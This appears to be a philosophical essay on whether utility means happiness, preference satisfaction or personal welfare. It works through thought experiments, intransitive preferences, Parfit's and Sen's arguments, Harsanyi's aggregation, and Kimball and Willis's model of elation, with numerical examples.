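Suppose a stranger with unlimited powers offers to double a woman's happiness for the rest of her life. In return, five people in a distant country, whom she would never have met or heard of, will die. The stranger will then wipe her memory of the deal. Many people think they would refuse, and how they expect to feel can't easily explain why. The woman might be horrified for the minute before the memory wipe, but that minute can't outweigh decades of doubled happiness.

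Ordinary reactions to the news also suggest that how bad people feel about an event can differ from how bad they think it is. A reader who learns that a factory fire has killed 1,000 people does not feel ten times as bad as she would if it had killed 100. She may still think the fire is about ten times as bad, and if she could prevent only one of two such fires, she would prevent the larger.

The hedonist can question whether people would refuse. Saying so is flattering, and nobody will have to act on it, because nobody will ever receive the offer. Most people in rich countries have also spent a few thousand dollars on a holiday or a newer car when a good charity might have saved a stranger's life with the money. This is a fair reason to distrust what people say about how much strangers matter to them. But it gives hedonism little support, since a holiday doesn't come close to doubling anyone's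 happiness. If someone will let a stranger die for a small pleasure but won't kill one for an enormous pleasure, the most likely explanation is that she cares a lot about not being a killer. That is also a preference about the world, because after the memory wipe she would feel just as innocent as before.

Prudence probably explains some refusals. People who harm others for gain usually get caught, and a promise of perfect secrecy sounds like a trap, so we may have learned to turn down such deals without thinking. But what causes a preference can differ from what the preference is about, as Broome's example of the gloomy man showed, and someone who fully believes in the memory wipe can still refuse because five people would die.

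A hedonist about welfare can accept all of this and say that the deal would be good for the woman and that she makes a sacrifice by refusing it. So the case is evidence only against psychological hedonism.

It matters that the stranger offers to double her happiness and not her utility. Happiness can double if it has a real neutral point, but the zero of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose the stranger instead offers her a deck in which nine cards out of ten double her utility and the tenth kills her. "Double" needs a fixed zero, so let death be 0 and her present life 1. By definition, she is then indifferent between keeping her present life for certain and taking an even chance of death or a life with a utility of 2. A 90% chance of the better life must be preferable, so she should draw. The same reasoning applies to every later card, and after 60 draws her chance of being alive is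 about 0.2%.

This sounds insane, but I suspect mostly because it is natural to hear "double your utility" as "double your happiness".

If the cards double only her happiness, she can refuse them all, or draw a few and stop, without violating any axiom. For example, if her happiness h starts at 1, death counts as 0 and her utility is ln(h + 1), she draws nine cards and refuses the tenth. After nine cards her happiness is 512, which has a utility of 6.240, while a 90% chance of 1,024 has an expected utility of 6.239. If she would not accept an even chance of death for any life, however happy, then no life has twice the utility of her current one, and the stranger cannot offer a card that doubles her utility.

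### Two pills

The woman who refuses the deal only gives up a gain. Accepting misery for the sake of something one will never know about is harder. Suppose her friend is dying and she has to choose between two pills, and that she will forget the choice afterwards. One pill cures him but leaves her believing for the rest of her life that he is dead. The other lets him die but leaves her believing that he is well and living happily abroad.

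Let his health, f, be 10 if he is cured and 0 if he dies, and let her mood, m, be 2 if she is grieving and 8 if she isn't. If her utility function is U = wf + m, where w is the weight she gives to his health, the cure scores 10w + 2 and the comforting belief scores 8. She chooses the cure if w is more than 0.6. With the weight of 3 from the earlier example, the cure scores 32. With a weight of 0.5 it scores only 7, so she lets him die, although she does care about him. Choosing the cure therefore shows that she cares about more than her own mood, but choosing the comforting belief would not show that she cares only about her mood.

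Some people answer that she chooses the cure because it makes her happier to think of him alive. She may well feel some relief as she swallows the pill, but it lasts only a moment compared with years of grief, so she would be choosing badly if she were choosing for the sake of her feelings. The hedonist could say that "the option she is happier to contemplate" just means the option she prefers, but then the claim, though true of everyone, is no longer about feelings.

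A hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure can favor the cure, because the friend's enjoyment of the extra years, if they are good, can outweigh her grief. The two pills therefore test only the view that her own feelings are all that matter to her.

Both cases are easier to discuss if we distinguish four ways of ranking histories. A history is everything that happens in the world if things turn out a certain way.

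| How she ranks histories | The deal | The two pills |
|---|---|---|
| By how they affect her feelings | Accept | Comforting belief |
| By their value for her own sake | Accept, unless a life bought with killing is worse for her | Comforting belief, unless having a living friend is good for her even while she mourns him |
| By their value from an impartial standpoint | Refuse | Cure |
| By what she would choose | Whichever she would take | Whichever she would take |

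Some writers call units of happiness "hedons" and units of utility "utilons". "Hedon" clearly refers to the ranking by feelings, but people use "utilon" for any of the other three, and then disagree about whether everyone maximises utilons. If a woman thinks she ought to refuse the deal but then accepts it, her action fits the ranking by choice but goes against her impartial values. The preference view is closest to the ranking by choice, although its defenders disagree about whether preferences are the same as choices.

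### Whether the theory says anything

Hausman (2012) quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman rejects this account of preference. One objection is that if utility is whatever a person's choices maximise, "people maximise utility" means only that people choose what they choose. The preference view would then avoid the problems of hedonism by making no claim about human beings.

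The philosopher Adrian Piper (2013) makes the charge in detail in "The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality", a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. Piper's target is the principle "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility". The theory places no limits on what a person may want for its own sake, so anything can be a source of utility. Whatever someone does, we can suppose that she wanted to do just that, and then her behaviour maximises her utility. The principle doesn't explain any action, because every possible action would confirm it. Piper concludes that the theory has to rule out some ends as irrational, but that it then no longer applies to everything people do. Piper allows that a restricted version may still be useful for investments, lottery tickets and insurance.

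Piper gives the example of Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, to be a poet and to make a lot of money. He decides that he would be happiest overall as a rich dentist. He then finds himself writing poems, going to readings and neglecting his patients, and he regrets the money and the cruises he is giving up. A utility theorist could say that he is acting irrationally, or that his behaviour shows poetry has moved to the top of his ranking and he is maximising utility after all. If that second answer is always available, nobody can ever fail to maximise. Piper argues that appealing to unconscious desires doesn't help, because one can always find an unconscious desire that a self-destructive action satisfies.

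Part of Sylvester's trouble comes from the older sense of "utility" as happiness. He ranked his careers by happiness, and on the preference view he might simply prefer writing poetry to being happy. Piper expects this reply and argues that the charge holds whatever "utility" means. I think that is right if his behaviour is our only evidence, but we usually have more. We can ask Sylvester which life he would choose if he could settle the matter today, and whether he would pay someone to keep him away from his desk. If he would pay, his writing poetry is better evidence of weak will than of a new ranking.

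Schwarz accepts that no behaviour can violate the principle by itself, since we can always imagine a person with a basic desire to behave in just that way. He replies that respectable scientific theories often cannot be tested in isolation either, and that scientists test them together with background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are. If one of them gives away her queen for nothing, something has gone wrong, and we cannot seriously suggest that she wanted to lose it. The principle yields predictions once we have independent evidence about what someone wants and believes.

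Piper also argues that the principle is inconsistent if it is meant to be both universal and informative. Maximising utility would then be an end that everyone has, yet a rational person could weigh it against other ends and perhaps give it up, in which case it would no longer be universal. I think this is a good argument against treating utility as a goal. It is weaker against the preference view, on which the woman with the two pills is trying to save her friend and the number only measures how much she wants to.

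### A pattern that no function fits

The theory does rule out some sets of preferences, whatever they are about. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave a famous example in 1955, which Piper (2014) restates in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. A Mr S can become a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one. Perhaps he goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are further apart. A utility function for him would need

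u(full) > u(associate) > u(assistant) > u(full),

which would make the utility of the full professorship greater than itself.

If Mr S starts with the assistant post, a head of department can charge him a bribe to move up to associate, another to move up to full professor and a third to go back to being an assistant. At $100 a time, he has spent $300 to end up where he began, and the cycle can repeat. Even if nobody exploits him, Mr S has no best option, because for each post there is another that he prefers. Yet he never contradicts himself about any pair of posts. Da Silva and Bonini, in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, make the general point that choices can avoid direct reversals and still fail to fit a single ordering.

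Piper replies that we could never show that anyone does this. Suppose a man called Cyril chooses F over G on Monday, G over H on Tuesday and H over F on Wednesday. We can always say that he changed his mind by Wednesday and now ranks H first, G second and F last. Each choice is then consistent with his ranking at the time. The psychologist Ward Edwards had rejected this kind of explanation in 1954, arguing that an experiment on choice is meaningless unless we assume that tastes stay constant during the experiment. Piper answers that the theory might still be meaningful if we claimed that it explained less, and that if it can't be defended in that form, we should reject the theory rather than the objection.

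The assumption that tastes stay constant is not part of the axioms, but evidence can bear on whether it holds. Davidson and his co-authors treated a cycle as evidence of irrational preferences, but would reconsider this if they learned that the person had changed his mind. Repetition can make the evidence stronger. If Cyril goes round the same cycle twenty times in an afternoon, we can reconcile his choices with the theory only by supposing that his tastes changed repeatedly, each time at the right moment. (Broome has a related argument, which Hadrien Mamou reconstructs, that transitivity is empty unless rationality limits what people may prefer, because we could otherwise redescribe the outcomes until any cycle disappears.) So Piper is right about the bare claim that every action maximises some utility function. But the claim that a person's preferences over a given period fit one function,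 with the outcomes described in advance, can be false, as it is for Mr S.

Not everyone agrees that Mr S is irrational. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because the utility of a difference need not grow in proportion to its size. Suppose that a step in rank is worth 10 to Mr S, an extra $500 is worth 6 and an extra $1,000 is worth 25. He then prefers the higher-ranked of any two neighbouring posts, by 10 to 6, but the better-paid of the two extremes, by 25 to 20. That is at least an intelligible way to compare jobs. If Baumann is right, some rational people have no utility function, which is a reason to doubt the theory as a standard of rationality. The theory would also exclude those people's preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it excludes nothing.

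### Whether people are consistent enough to have one

Mr S is invented, but real people also make choices that no single function fits. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of those asked, 82% took the sure money. In another problem, 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the popular answer to the first problem requires

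u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400),

which simplifies to 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). The popular answer to the other problem requires the opposite. Anyone who gives both answers violates independence, at least if money is all that the outcomes contain.

The theorem may not apply even to perfectly consistent people. Wedgwood points out that every version of it assumes a complete ranking of an infinite range of prospects, and he argues that even an ideally rational person need not have one. On what he calls the formalist interpretation, a utility function only redescribes a ranking, so someone without a complete ranking has no unique function. On the realist interpretation, the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, which could exist even where the theorem can't be used to prove it. Wedgwood goes further and argues that preferences, as this view understands them, need not even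 be coherent. He would have rational choices maximise expected goodness instead, which would make the theory about something beyond preference again, though not necessarily pleasure.

A defender of the preference view can accept a range of utility functions instead of a unique one. Suppose the woman choosing between trips would give up a week in Lisbon for a 70% chance of Tokyo, would not give it up for a 50% chance, and can't say what she would do in between. Then any utility for Lisbon between 0.5 and 0.7 fits her preferences, and all of these functions rank Lisbon above a week at home. Contradictory preferences are harder to handle than gaps like this. If she gives both popular answers in Kahneman and Tversky's problems, no function fits them, and someone has to decide which answer to treat as a mistake.

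Inconsistency of this kind is not a reason to return to defining utility by feelings. If a person's choices are too unstable to fix the weight she gives her friend's health, they are also too unstable to fix a utility function of her mood alone. An unstable weight can still settle some questions. Suppose her choices imply a weight of 0.8 when she is tired and 4 when she has just visited him. She has no single utility function, but she would give him the cure at any weight in that range, because they are all above 0.6.

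## The view that utility should measure a person's own good

Suppose a local council has money for people who look after sick relatives, and an official has to work out how much the woman who went home to nurse her father has lost by going. Her utility function ranks going above staying, so if he read it as a measure of her welfare, he would conclude that she has gained and needs nothing. Her feelings are a better guide, since she is less happy than she was. But they may not cover everything. If her employer promised to keep her job open and then secretly gave it away, many people would say that she was worse off from that day, although she felt no different.

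The official needs to know how well a person's life is going for her. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) distinguishes how far a person has got what she prefers from how good her experiences are, either of which the official might measure instead. Adler considers it highly controversial to say that welfare consists only of good experiences, and more plausible to say that they are one part of it. Those who want utility to measure a person's own good also have to explain why her preferences are not enough.

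### Wanting what does not benefit you

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If a person's welfare depends on the satisfaction of all his desires, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory. His utility function correctly ranks the recovery above the death, because he prefers it, but the recovery is good for the stranger and not for him. The theory also implies that the benefit to Parfit isn't tiny, because stronger desires bring larger benefits and his desire was strong.

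Parfit sacrificed nothing for that preference, but Mark Overvold described a case in which someone does. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons complete their education and have happy lives. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds that the father knows when he decides that he would otherwise have a long and fairly satisfying life, with some spells of guilt that he would learn to overcome, and that his sons would do a little less well.

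He has plainly sacrificed himself. To count as a sacrifice, an act must be voluntary and informed, and it must leave the agent worse off than something else he could have done. If the act is voluntary, it is what he most wants to do. If he is also fully informed, a theory that identifies his good with his informed preferences implies that the act is best for him, so it can't leave him worse off. The same reasoning applies to every other supposed sacrifice, so the theory makes self-sacrifice logically impossible. Heathwood lists Griffin, Darwall and Sumner among the philosophers who accept the objection, along with Richard Brandt, who had once held a theory of the kind Overvold attacked.

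Economists who define utility by what people choose can reach the same result. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls this approach "definitional egoism", because even "a raving altruist" then appears to be maximising her own utility. The definition causes problems only when someone takes "her own utility" to mean "her own good".

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If knowing this does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen calls action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because other people's pain pains you and you may be acting to relieve your own. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his statement that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

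The woman who nurses her father may have both. On Sen's account, she acted from commitment if she would still have gone when she expected another choice to be better for her, even if going turns out to be best for her. Peacock (2019) concludes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that a choice is committed because of the reason for it, whatever its effect on the person's welfare. So the official can't infer that she is better off because she chose to go, or that she is worse off because she went out of duty.

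Sen doubted that one preference ordering could represent all this, and suggested that people also rank their rankings, as when someone prefers lamb but wishes she preferred vegetarian food. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, keeps a single ordering that includes everything a person cares about, including commitments. If we left commitments out of her preferences and identified her welfare with the satisfaction of the rest, following her conscience would make her worse off whenever it conflicted with those preferences. Hausman thinks that doing the right thing is sometimes bad for people, but rejects the implication that it is always bad for those who would rather do something else. On his usage, a commitment can be a term in a person's utility function, but that function can differ from her welfare.

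### Better information

Some preferences are bad for a person only because she has made a mistake. For example, a man who prefers cycling to staying in because he does not know it will rain will regret going. Harsanyi proposed using informed preferences to deal with such cases. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, quotes his definition of these as the preferences someone would hold if he knew every relevant fact and "had made full use of this information". Harsanyi also excluded preferences he considered spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands. Sidgwick had discussed a similar account, which defines a man's good as what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Philosophers often quote this passage, but Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject the account.

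Requiring preferences to be fully informed solves the problem in the cyclist's case but not in the father's, because the father already had full information. It doesn't help in the stranger's case either, since learning more about the stranger might only make Parfit want his recovery more.

Some people might also want strange or terrible things while knowing all the facts. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on different lawns, even though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. In another example, a man most wants to cause as much pain as possible without being detected. If informed preferences determine welfare, these lives may be the best ones for the men who want them. One could reply that well-informed people never actually want such things. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who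 agrees that the imagined life would be bad for the man who prefers it has already rejected the theory.

In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips describes a very depressed person who may want above all to stay in bed and be left alone, and may not care whether she is ill. He doubts that this makes her better off sick in bed than healthy and out walking in the woods. He argues that we discount preferences based on false beliefs or weak imagination because we expect them to miss what is good for us, so there must already be a good for them to miss. A defender of informed preferences can answer that the cyclist's mistake is a failure by his own standards, since he wants to stay dry. This answer works well for the cyclist but is less useful for the depressed woman if none of her other wishes conflicts with staying in bed. In that case, anyone who still thinks she would be better off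 outside is relying on some other idea of her good.

### Preferences about one's own life

The stranger's recovery seems irrelevant to Parfit's welfare because it isn't part of his life. Parfit's Success Theory therefore counts only a person's preferences about her own life. He contrasts it with preference-hedonism, on which only her mental states matter, and which of them are better depends on her preferences rather than on how pleasant they are. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference-hedonist can say that this was better for him, although it was less pleasant. But she can't say that a secret betrayal is bad for someone who never feels its effects, whereas the Success Theory implies that it is bad if the person wants not to be betrayed.

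It is hard to say which preferences are about one's own life. A man in exile, who can never hear from his children, might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should reject this as a trick of wording. If an avalanche kills one of the children, it isn't bad for the exile. But if one of his strongest desires was to be a good parent, and his children's lives go wrong because of how he brought them up, that is bad for him even if he never learns of it. Parfit adds that it would be bad for him even if it happened after his death, since his death only ensures that he never finds out.

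In a footnote to *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), Overvold proposes that a desire counts towards a person's self-interest only if, logically, what he wants could not be the case at a given time unless he existed at that time. The sons can be at college whether or not their father is alive, so his desire that they go there doesn't count. His desire to enjoy his own old age does count, because he could not enjoy it without existing. Going by the desires that count, he would do better to live, so his death is again a sacrifice.

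The test's result depends on how he describes what he wants. Suppose he wants to be a father who gives his sons everything he has. He has to exist to be such a father, so this desire counts, and if it is strong enough, dying is in his interest after all. *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* raises a related worry, that on Overvold's view it might never be against a person's interest to act morally. Heathwood objects that the test also excludes too much. If a man most wants his team to win tonight, and it wins, the evening went well for him in at least one respect, even though the team could have won without his existing.

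Heathwood keeps all desires but changes how we compare lives. For each life the father could lead, Heathwood adds up the strengths of the desires satisfied in it and subtracts the strengths of those frustrated, rather than asking which life the father prefers. Suppose his wish to send his sons to college has a strength of 100, and each further year of life would bring him a net 10 from everything else. If he dies, his life scores 100 from now on. If he lives for another 30 years, it scores 300 − 100 = 200. He prefers to die, but living would be better for him, so the theory can count his death as a sacrifice. With only 15 years left, living would score 50, so dying would be better for him under the theory. Heathwood accepts that his theory can seem to allow too little self-sacrifice, but argues that the apparent counterexamples look much less like sacrifices once we describe them properly.

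Parfit has a different objection to adding up desires. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with a powerful desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5, and your regret at being an addict has a strength of 1 each day, every day of addiction adds 4 to your total. Yet you would rather not be an addict, and it is very hard to believe the drug is doing you good.

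Parfit would count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You have a global preference not to be addicted, so addiction is bad for you. But the father's preference for the shorter life in which his sons go to college is also global. Relying on global preferences therefore gives the right answer about the addict but the wrong one about the father, the opposite of what adding up desires gives. To get both right, a global theory has to exclude what the father wants for his sons' sake, so it again has to define which preferences are about his own life.

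### Goods on a list

On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and enjoying sadistic pleasure. The theory gives plausible answers about the man who counts grass and the man who secretly causes pain. It also explains why the father loses by dying, since he gives up many years of the goods on the list.

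An objective list theory could agree with the Success Theory about every actual case and still explain the cases differently. For example, both could imply that deception is bad for people. The Success Theory attributes this to people's desire not to be deceived, whereas an objective list theory treats the harm as the reason for that desire.

Someone has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. Philips says that attempts to rank such goods seem hopeless, and thinks that much of the appeal of using preferences was that it seemed to avoid the task. A list can also count things as good for a person who doesn't care about them. Hedonists think that knowledge would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it, and infer that its value must lie in the enjoyment or the desire.

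Parfit replies that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose knowledge, k, and enjoyment of it, e, contribute k × e to a person's welfare. Knowledge without enjoyment is then worth nothing, as the hedonists say, but so is enjoyment without knowledge. If their inference were valid, it would equally show that only knowledge matters. Parfit suggests that what is good for people may be a combination, such as having knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them.

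These theories give a person's own mental states very different places:

| Theory of welfare | How her own mental states count | Is a deception she never discovers bad for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | They are all that counts, and pleasantness ranks them | No, unless it costs her pleasure |
| Preference-hedonism | They are all that counts, and her preferences rank them | No, unless it gives her experiences she likes less |
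| Informed preferences | As much as she would care about them if she knew the facts | Yes, if she would then mind |
| Success Theory | As much as she cares about them among her aims for her own life | Yes, if she wants not to be deceived |
| Objective list | As much as the list says | Yes, if deception is on the list |
| Parfit's combination | Necessary, but not enough without worthwhile objects | Yes, if she loses something worthwhile, such as a real friendship |

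### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, since people are not always self-interested and can be wrong about what will benefit them. This seems to undermine cost-benefit analysis, which measures benefits by what people are willing to pay. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, answers that preferences can be evidence of welfare even though welfare does not consist in satisfying them.

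A person's choice is good evidence of what is good for her only if she has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of her own good, and is aiming at it. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, shows how these conditions can fail. Someone might drink water containing arsenic because she doesn't know what arsenic is. Or she might drink it knowing it will kill her, because only her death will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned.

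To tell when the conditions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. One can accept these without deciding between the theories in the table. On Hersch's reading, we use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well for themselves. We can then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

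Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support using surveys of life satisfaction or statistics on life expectancy. When these measures favour one policy and people's choices favour another, Hausman's account gives no way to decide between them. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Both objections count against treating preferences as the standard measure of welfare, but Hausman's conditions remain useful for deciding when to set a particular choice aside. A commuter who picks the quieter of two trains is probably aiming at his own comfort and knows which one he likes. The woman who went home was not choosing for her own sake, so the official would learn more by asking about her sleep, her savings and her friends.

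### Counting Bob twice

Other-regarding preferences cause a further problem when a planner adds up utilities. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi uses his 1955 theorem to argue that a moral judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with equal weights if the judge treats everyone alike:

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.

Harsanyi says that most people's preferences are not completely selfish, because they give some weight to family, friends and even strangers.

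Suppose Bob cares only about his own happiness, b, so that his utility is b. Ann cares about her own happiness, a, and half as much about Bob's, so hers is a + 0.5b. The planner's sum is a + 1.5b. Ng gives figures for two plans (the names are new):

| | Bob's happiness | Ann's happiness | Total happiness | Bob's utility | Ann's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
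| Plan y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Plan x produces more happiness, but a planner who adds utilities chooses y, because he counts Bob's happiness once in Bob's utility and again, at half weight, in Ann's. Ann prefers x even after taking Bob into account, since her utility is 8 under x and 5 under y. Her concern for Bob therefore leads the planner to choose the plan she likes less. The distortion grows with the number of people who care about Bob. If he had ten friends like Ann, his happiness would count six times as much as that of someone with no friends.

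Ng reports that Harsanyi's remedy, in a 1995 paper, was to leave out all preferences about what other people get, including kind ones. Ann then contributes only a, and the total is a + b. The planner is no longer adding up people's full utility functions, but that may not be a loss if the aim is to measure their good. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the theorem's support for utilitarianism is doubtful unless the numbers it adds are connected to well-being.

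Ng objects that Harsanyi's remedy leaves out too much. When a child dies, the mother's grief may be worse for her than starvation, and a planner should not ignore it just because it is about someone else. Ng separates "minding", where another person's welfare changes how you feel, from "concerning", where it changes what you choose beyond any effect on your feelings. This is close to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Ng thinks the planner should count minding but not concerning. If Ann's happiness rises by 0.2 whenever Bob's rises by 1, that 0.2 is part of her own happiness, so including it is not double counting.

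Ng's version is better, but it can still lead a planner to oppose something that everyone involved wants. Suppose a father and his son each have 5 units of happiness. If the father gave up some comforts for his son, his own happiness would fall to 2 and his son's would rise to 7. He gives his son's happiness twice the weight of his own, so his utility would rise from 5 + 10 = 15 to 2 + 14 = 16. The son cares only about his own happiness and also prefers the gift. But total happiness would fall from 10 to 9, so a planner who ignores the father's concern for his son must rank the gift as a change for the worse. This violates Harsanyi's condition that if somebody prefers an outcome and nobody prefers the alternative, the moral judge must prefer it too. The conflict could not arise here if the father gave his son's happiness no more weight than his own, because any gift they both preferred would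 then increase the total. The planner could let parents make such gifts anyway, but he would then sometimes allow an outcome with less total good for the people in it.

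## The view that feelings are one term among several

The woman who went home to nurse her father would still rather be cheerful there than miserable. If a neighbour offers to sit with him on Thursdays so that she can sing in a choir, she may accept because she loves singing. But she would refuse if her father disliked the neighbour and dreaded Thursdays. A utility function that represents her preferences therefore has to include both his comfort and her mood.

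The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow feelings to be one term among several in a utility function. The proof about the man who cares only about red cars assumes only that each outcome has a number, so it also works when that number combines a father's comfort with a daughter's mood, or includes further terms such as knowledge.

A person's own feelings can count in her utility function and still decide few of her choices. Take the function U = 3f + m again, where f is the friend's health and m is the woman's own mood, both scored from 0 to 10. Raising his health from 4 to 8 adds 12 points, while the largest possible improvement in her mood adds 10, so she will never give up that much of his health to feel better. But if two hospitals would treat him equally well, she will choose the one she finds less depressing to visit. Judging her by only one kind of choice could be misleading, since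 her sacrifices might suggest that she doesn't care how she feels, and her choice of sofa might suggest that she cares about nothing else.

Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, note that people pay for therapy their insurance doesn't cover, and put up with the side effects of antidepressants, to feel better. This behaviour is hard to explain if feelings are not a term in the utility function at all. But people also work long hours at grim jobs to put their children through college, and some knowingly sacrifice happiness to ambition and would do it again, which is hard to explain if feelings are the only term.

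### News and mood

Kimball and Willis use "happiness" for how good or bad a person feels at a given time, and divide it into two parts:

happiness = baseline mood + elation.

Baseline mood is the lasting part of happiness. They think it depends on things like genes, sleep, exercise, time with friends, social rank and how pleasant the person's current activity is. They compare it to health because people want both, can improve both, often don't know how, and sometimes accept less of either for a career.

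Elation is a short-lived reaction to news about how well the person's life will go by the standard of her own preferences. Kimball and Willis start with her lifetime utility at time t:

v(t) = E(t)[U(t) + βU(t+1) + β²U(t+2) + …].

Here E(t) means the average over what might happen, given what she knows at t, and β is a discount factor. Each period's U depends on her circumstances, her actions and her baseline mood. It can also include things that happen after her death, if she cares about them. The news at time t is the difference between her lifetime utility now and what she expected it to be just before:

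ι(t) = v(t) − E(t−1)[v(t)].

Elation rises with this difference and with similar differences in the recent past. When the news is bad, elation is negative, and Kimball and Willis call it dismay.

Suppose a woman's lifetime utility will be 100 if her friend recovers and 50 if he dies. If she thinks he has an 80% chance of recovering, she expects 90, so news of his recovery is a surprise of +10 and news of his death is a surprise of −40. If she thinks he has a 20% chance, she expects 60, and the surprises are +40 and −10. His recovery is worth 50 points to her in both cases, but the surprise is four times as large when she had nearly given up hope. A few months later her elation has gone, although he is still well and she values his health as much as before.

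This would explain why feelings often drift back after a lasting change. Kimball and Willis cite a study in which people who had won large lotteries less than a year earlier were only slightly more satisfied with their lives. They also cite evidence that people's happiness fell less, and for less time, after a husband or wife died if they had known the death was coming. On their account, these people had already absorbed some of the news before the death.

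Kimball, Raymond and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Dynamics, Reference Dependence, and Motivated Beliefs in U.S. Presidential Elections*, tested how expectations affected happiness over four elections. Happiness responded to how far the result differed from what people expected. It also responded to whether the result changed the party in power, and that effect faded more slowly. An account based only on surprise would miss the second effect. Kimball and Willis define baseline mood to include any predictable effect, so accounting for this one is not much of a test of their model.

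Elation is useful mainly as a sign of what someone wants. Kimball and Willis describe how one of them watched his daughter open letters from the colleges she had applied to. Her joy at getting into the expensive one persuaded him that she valued it far more than the cheaper one. The joy was evidence that she wanted to go there, even if joy was not her reason for wanting to. The evidence was imperfect, since she would presumably have been less elated if she had counted on getting in. In a 2005 survey, Americans' happiness dipped after Hurricane Katrina and almost as much after an earthquake in Pakistan. Kimball and Willis take the second dip as a sign that Americans cared a surprising amount about people on the other side of the world.

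The model also helps explain why people confuse happiness with utility. If a person can't change her baseline mood, elation is the only part of her happiness that depends on her choices. The option with the highest lifetime utility also gives her the best news, so she would choose the same thing whether she was pursuing happiness or everything she cares about. The proof assumes that her expectations are accurate on average and that elation is proportional to news. The two aims can lead to different choices once she can affect her baseline mood, for instance by turning down a promotion that would mean sleeping an hour less each night.

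It is hard to prove from choices alone that baseline mood is a term in a person's utility function. Suppose a woman's utility is c + m, where c is her income and m is her mood, and her mood depends only on her hours of exercise, x, so that m = x. The function c + 2x − m gives every life she could actually lead the same value as c + m does, but it describes someone who loves exercise and dislikes being in a good mood. Kimball and Willis acknowledge this problem and answer it with an assumption from outside the theory. They might assume, for example, that talk therapy matters to people only through its effect on their mood, apart from the time and money it takes. That seems safe, since few people would pay for the appointments if they expected to feel no better. With assumptions like this, researchers can try to estimate how much weight mood has.

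### Counting gladness twice

The woman is glad when her friend recovers. A model of her values should add her gladness to the value of his recovery only if the number for his recovery doesn't already include it.

Suppose she would give up something worth 10 points for his recovery if she would never hear about it, and something worth 14 if she would. Hearing about it is then worth 4 points to her, and we can assume this is entirely because of her gladness. The correct total is 14. But an analyst who worked out the value of his recovery from her ordinary choices would already get 14, because she ordinarily expects to hear. If the analyst then added 4 for her gladness, the total would be 18, with the gladness counted twice.

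Suppose instead that she would give up 14 points in both cases. Her gladness is then only a side effect of getting what she wanted, so the model should add nothing for it, however strong it is.

Even if she wants the gladness for its own sake, adding a fixed amount for it can be a mistake, because elation depends on what she expected. Suppose she has to choose a hospital for her friend, and his recovery is worth 10 points apart from her feelings. Hospital A cures 80% of such patients. Hospital B cures 50% but would save her money worth 3.2 points.

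| How the model treats her feelings | Hospital A | Hospital B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 8 | 8.2 | B |
| Adds 4 points if he recovers | 11.2 | 10.2 | A |
| Adds half of every surprise, good or bad | 8 | 8.2 | B |
| Adds half of a good surprise and all of a bad one | 7.2 | 6.95 | A |

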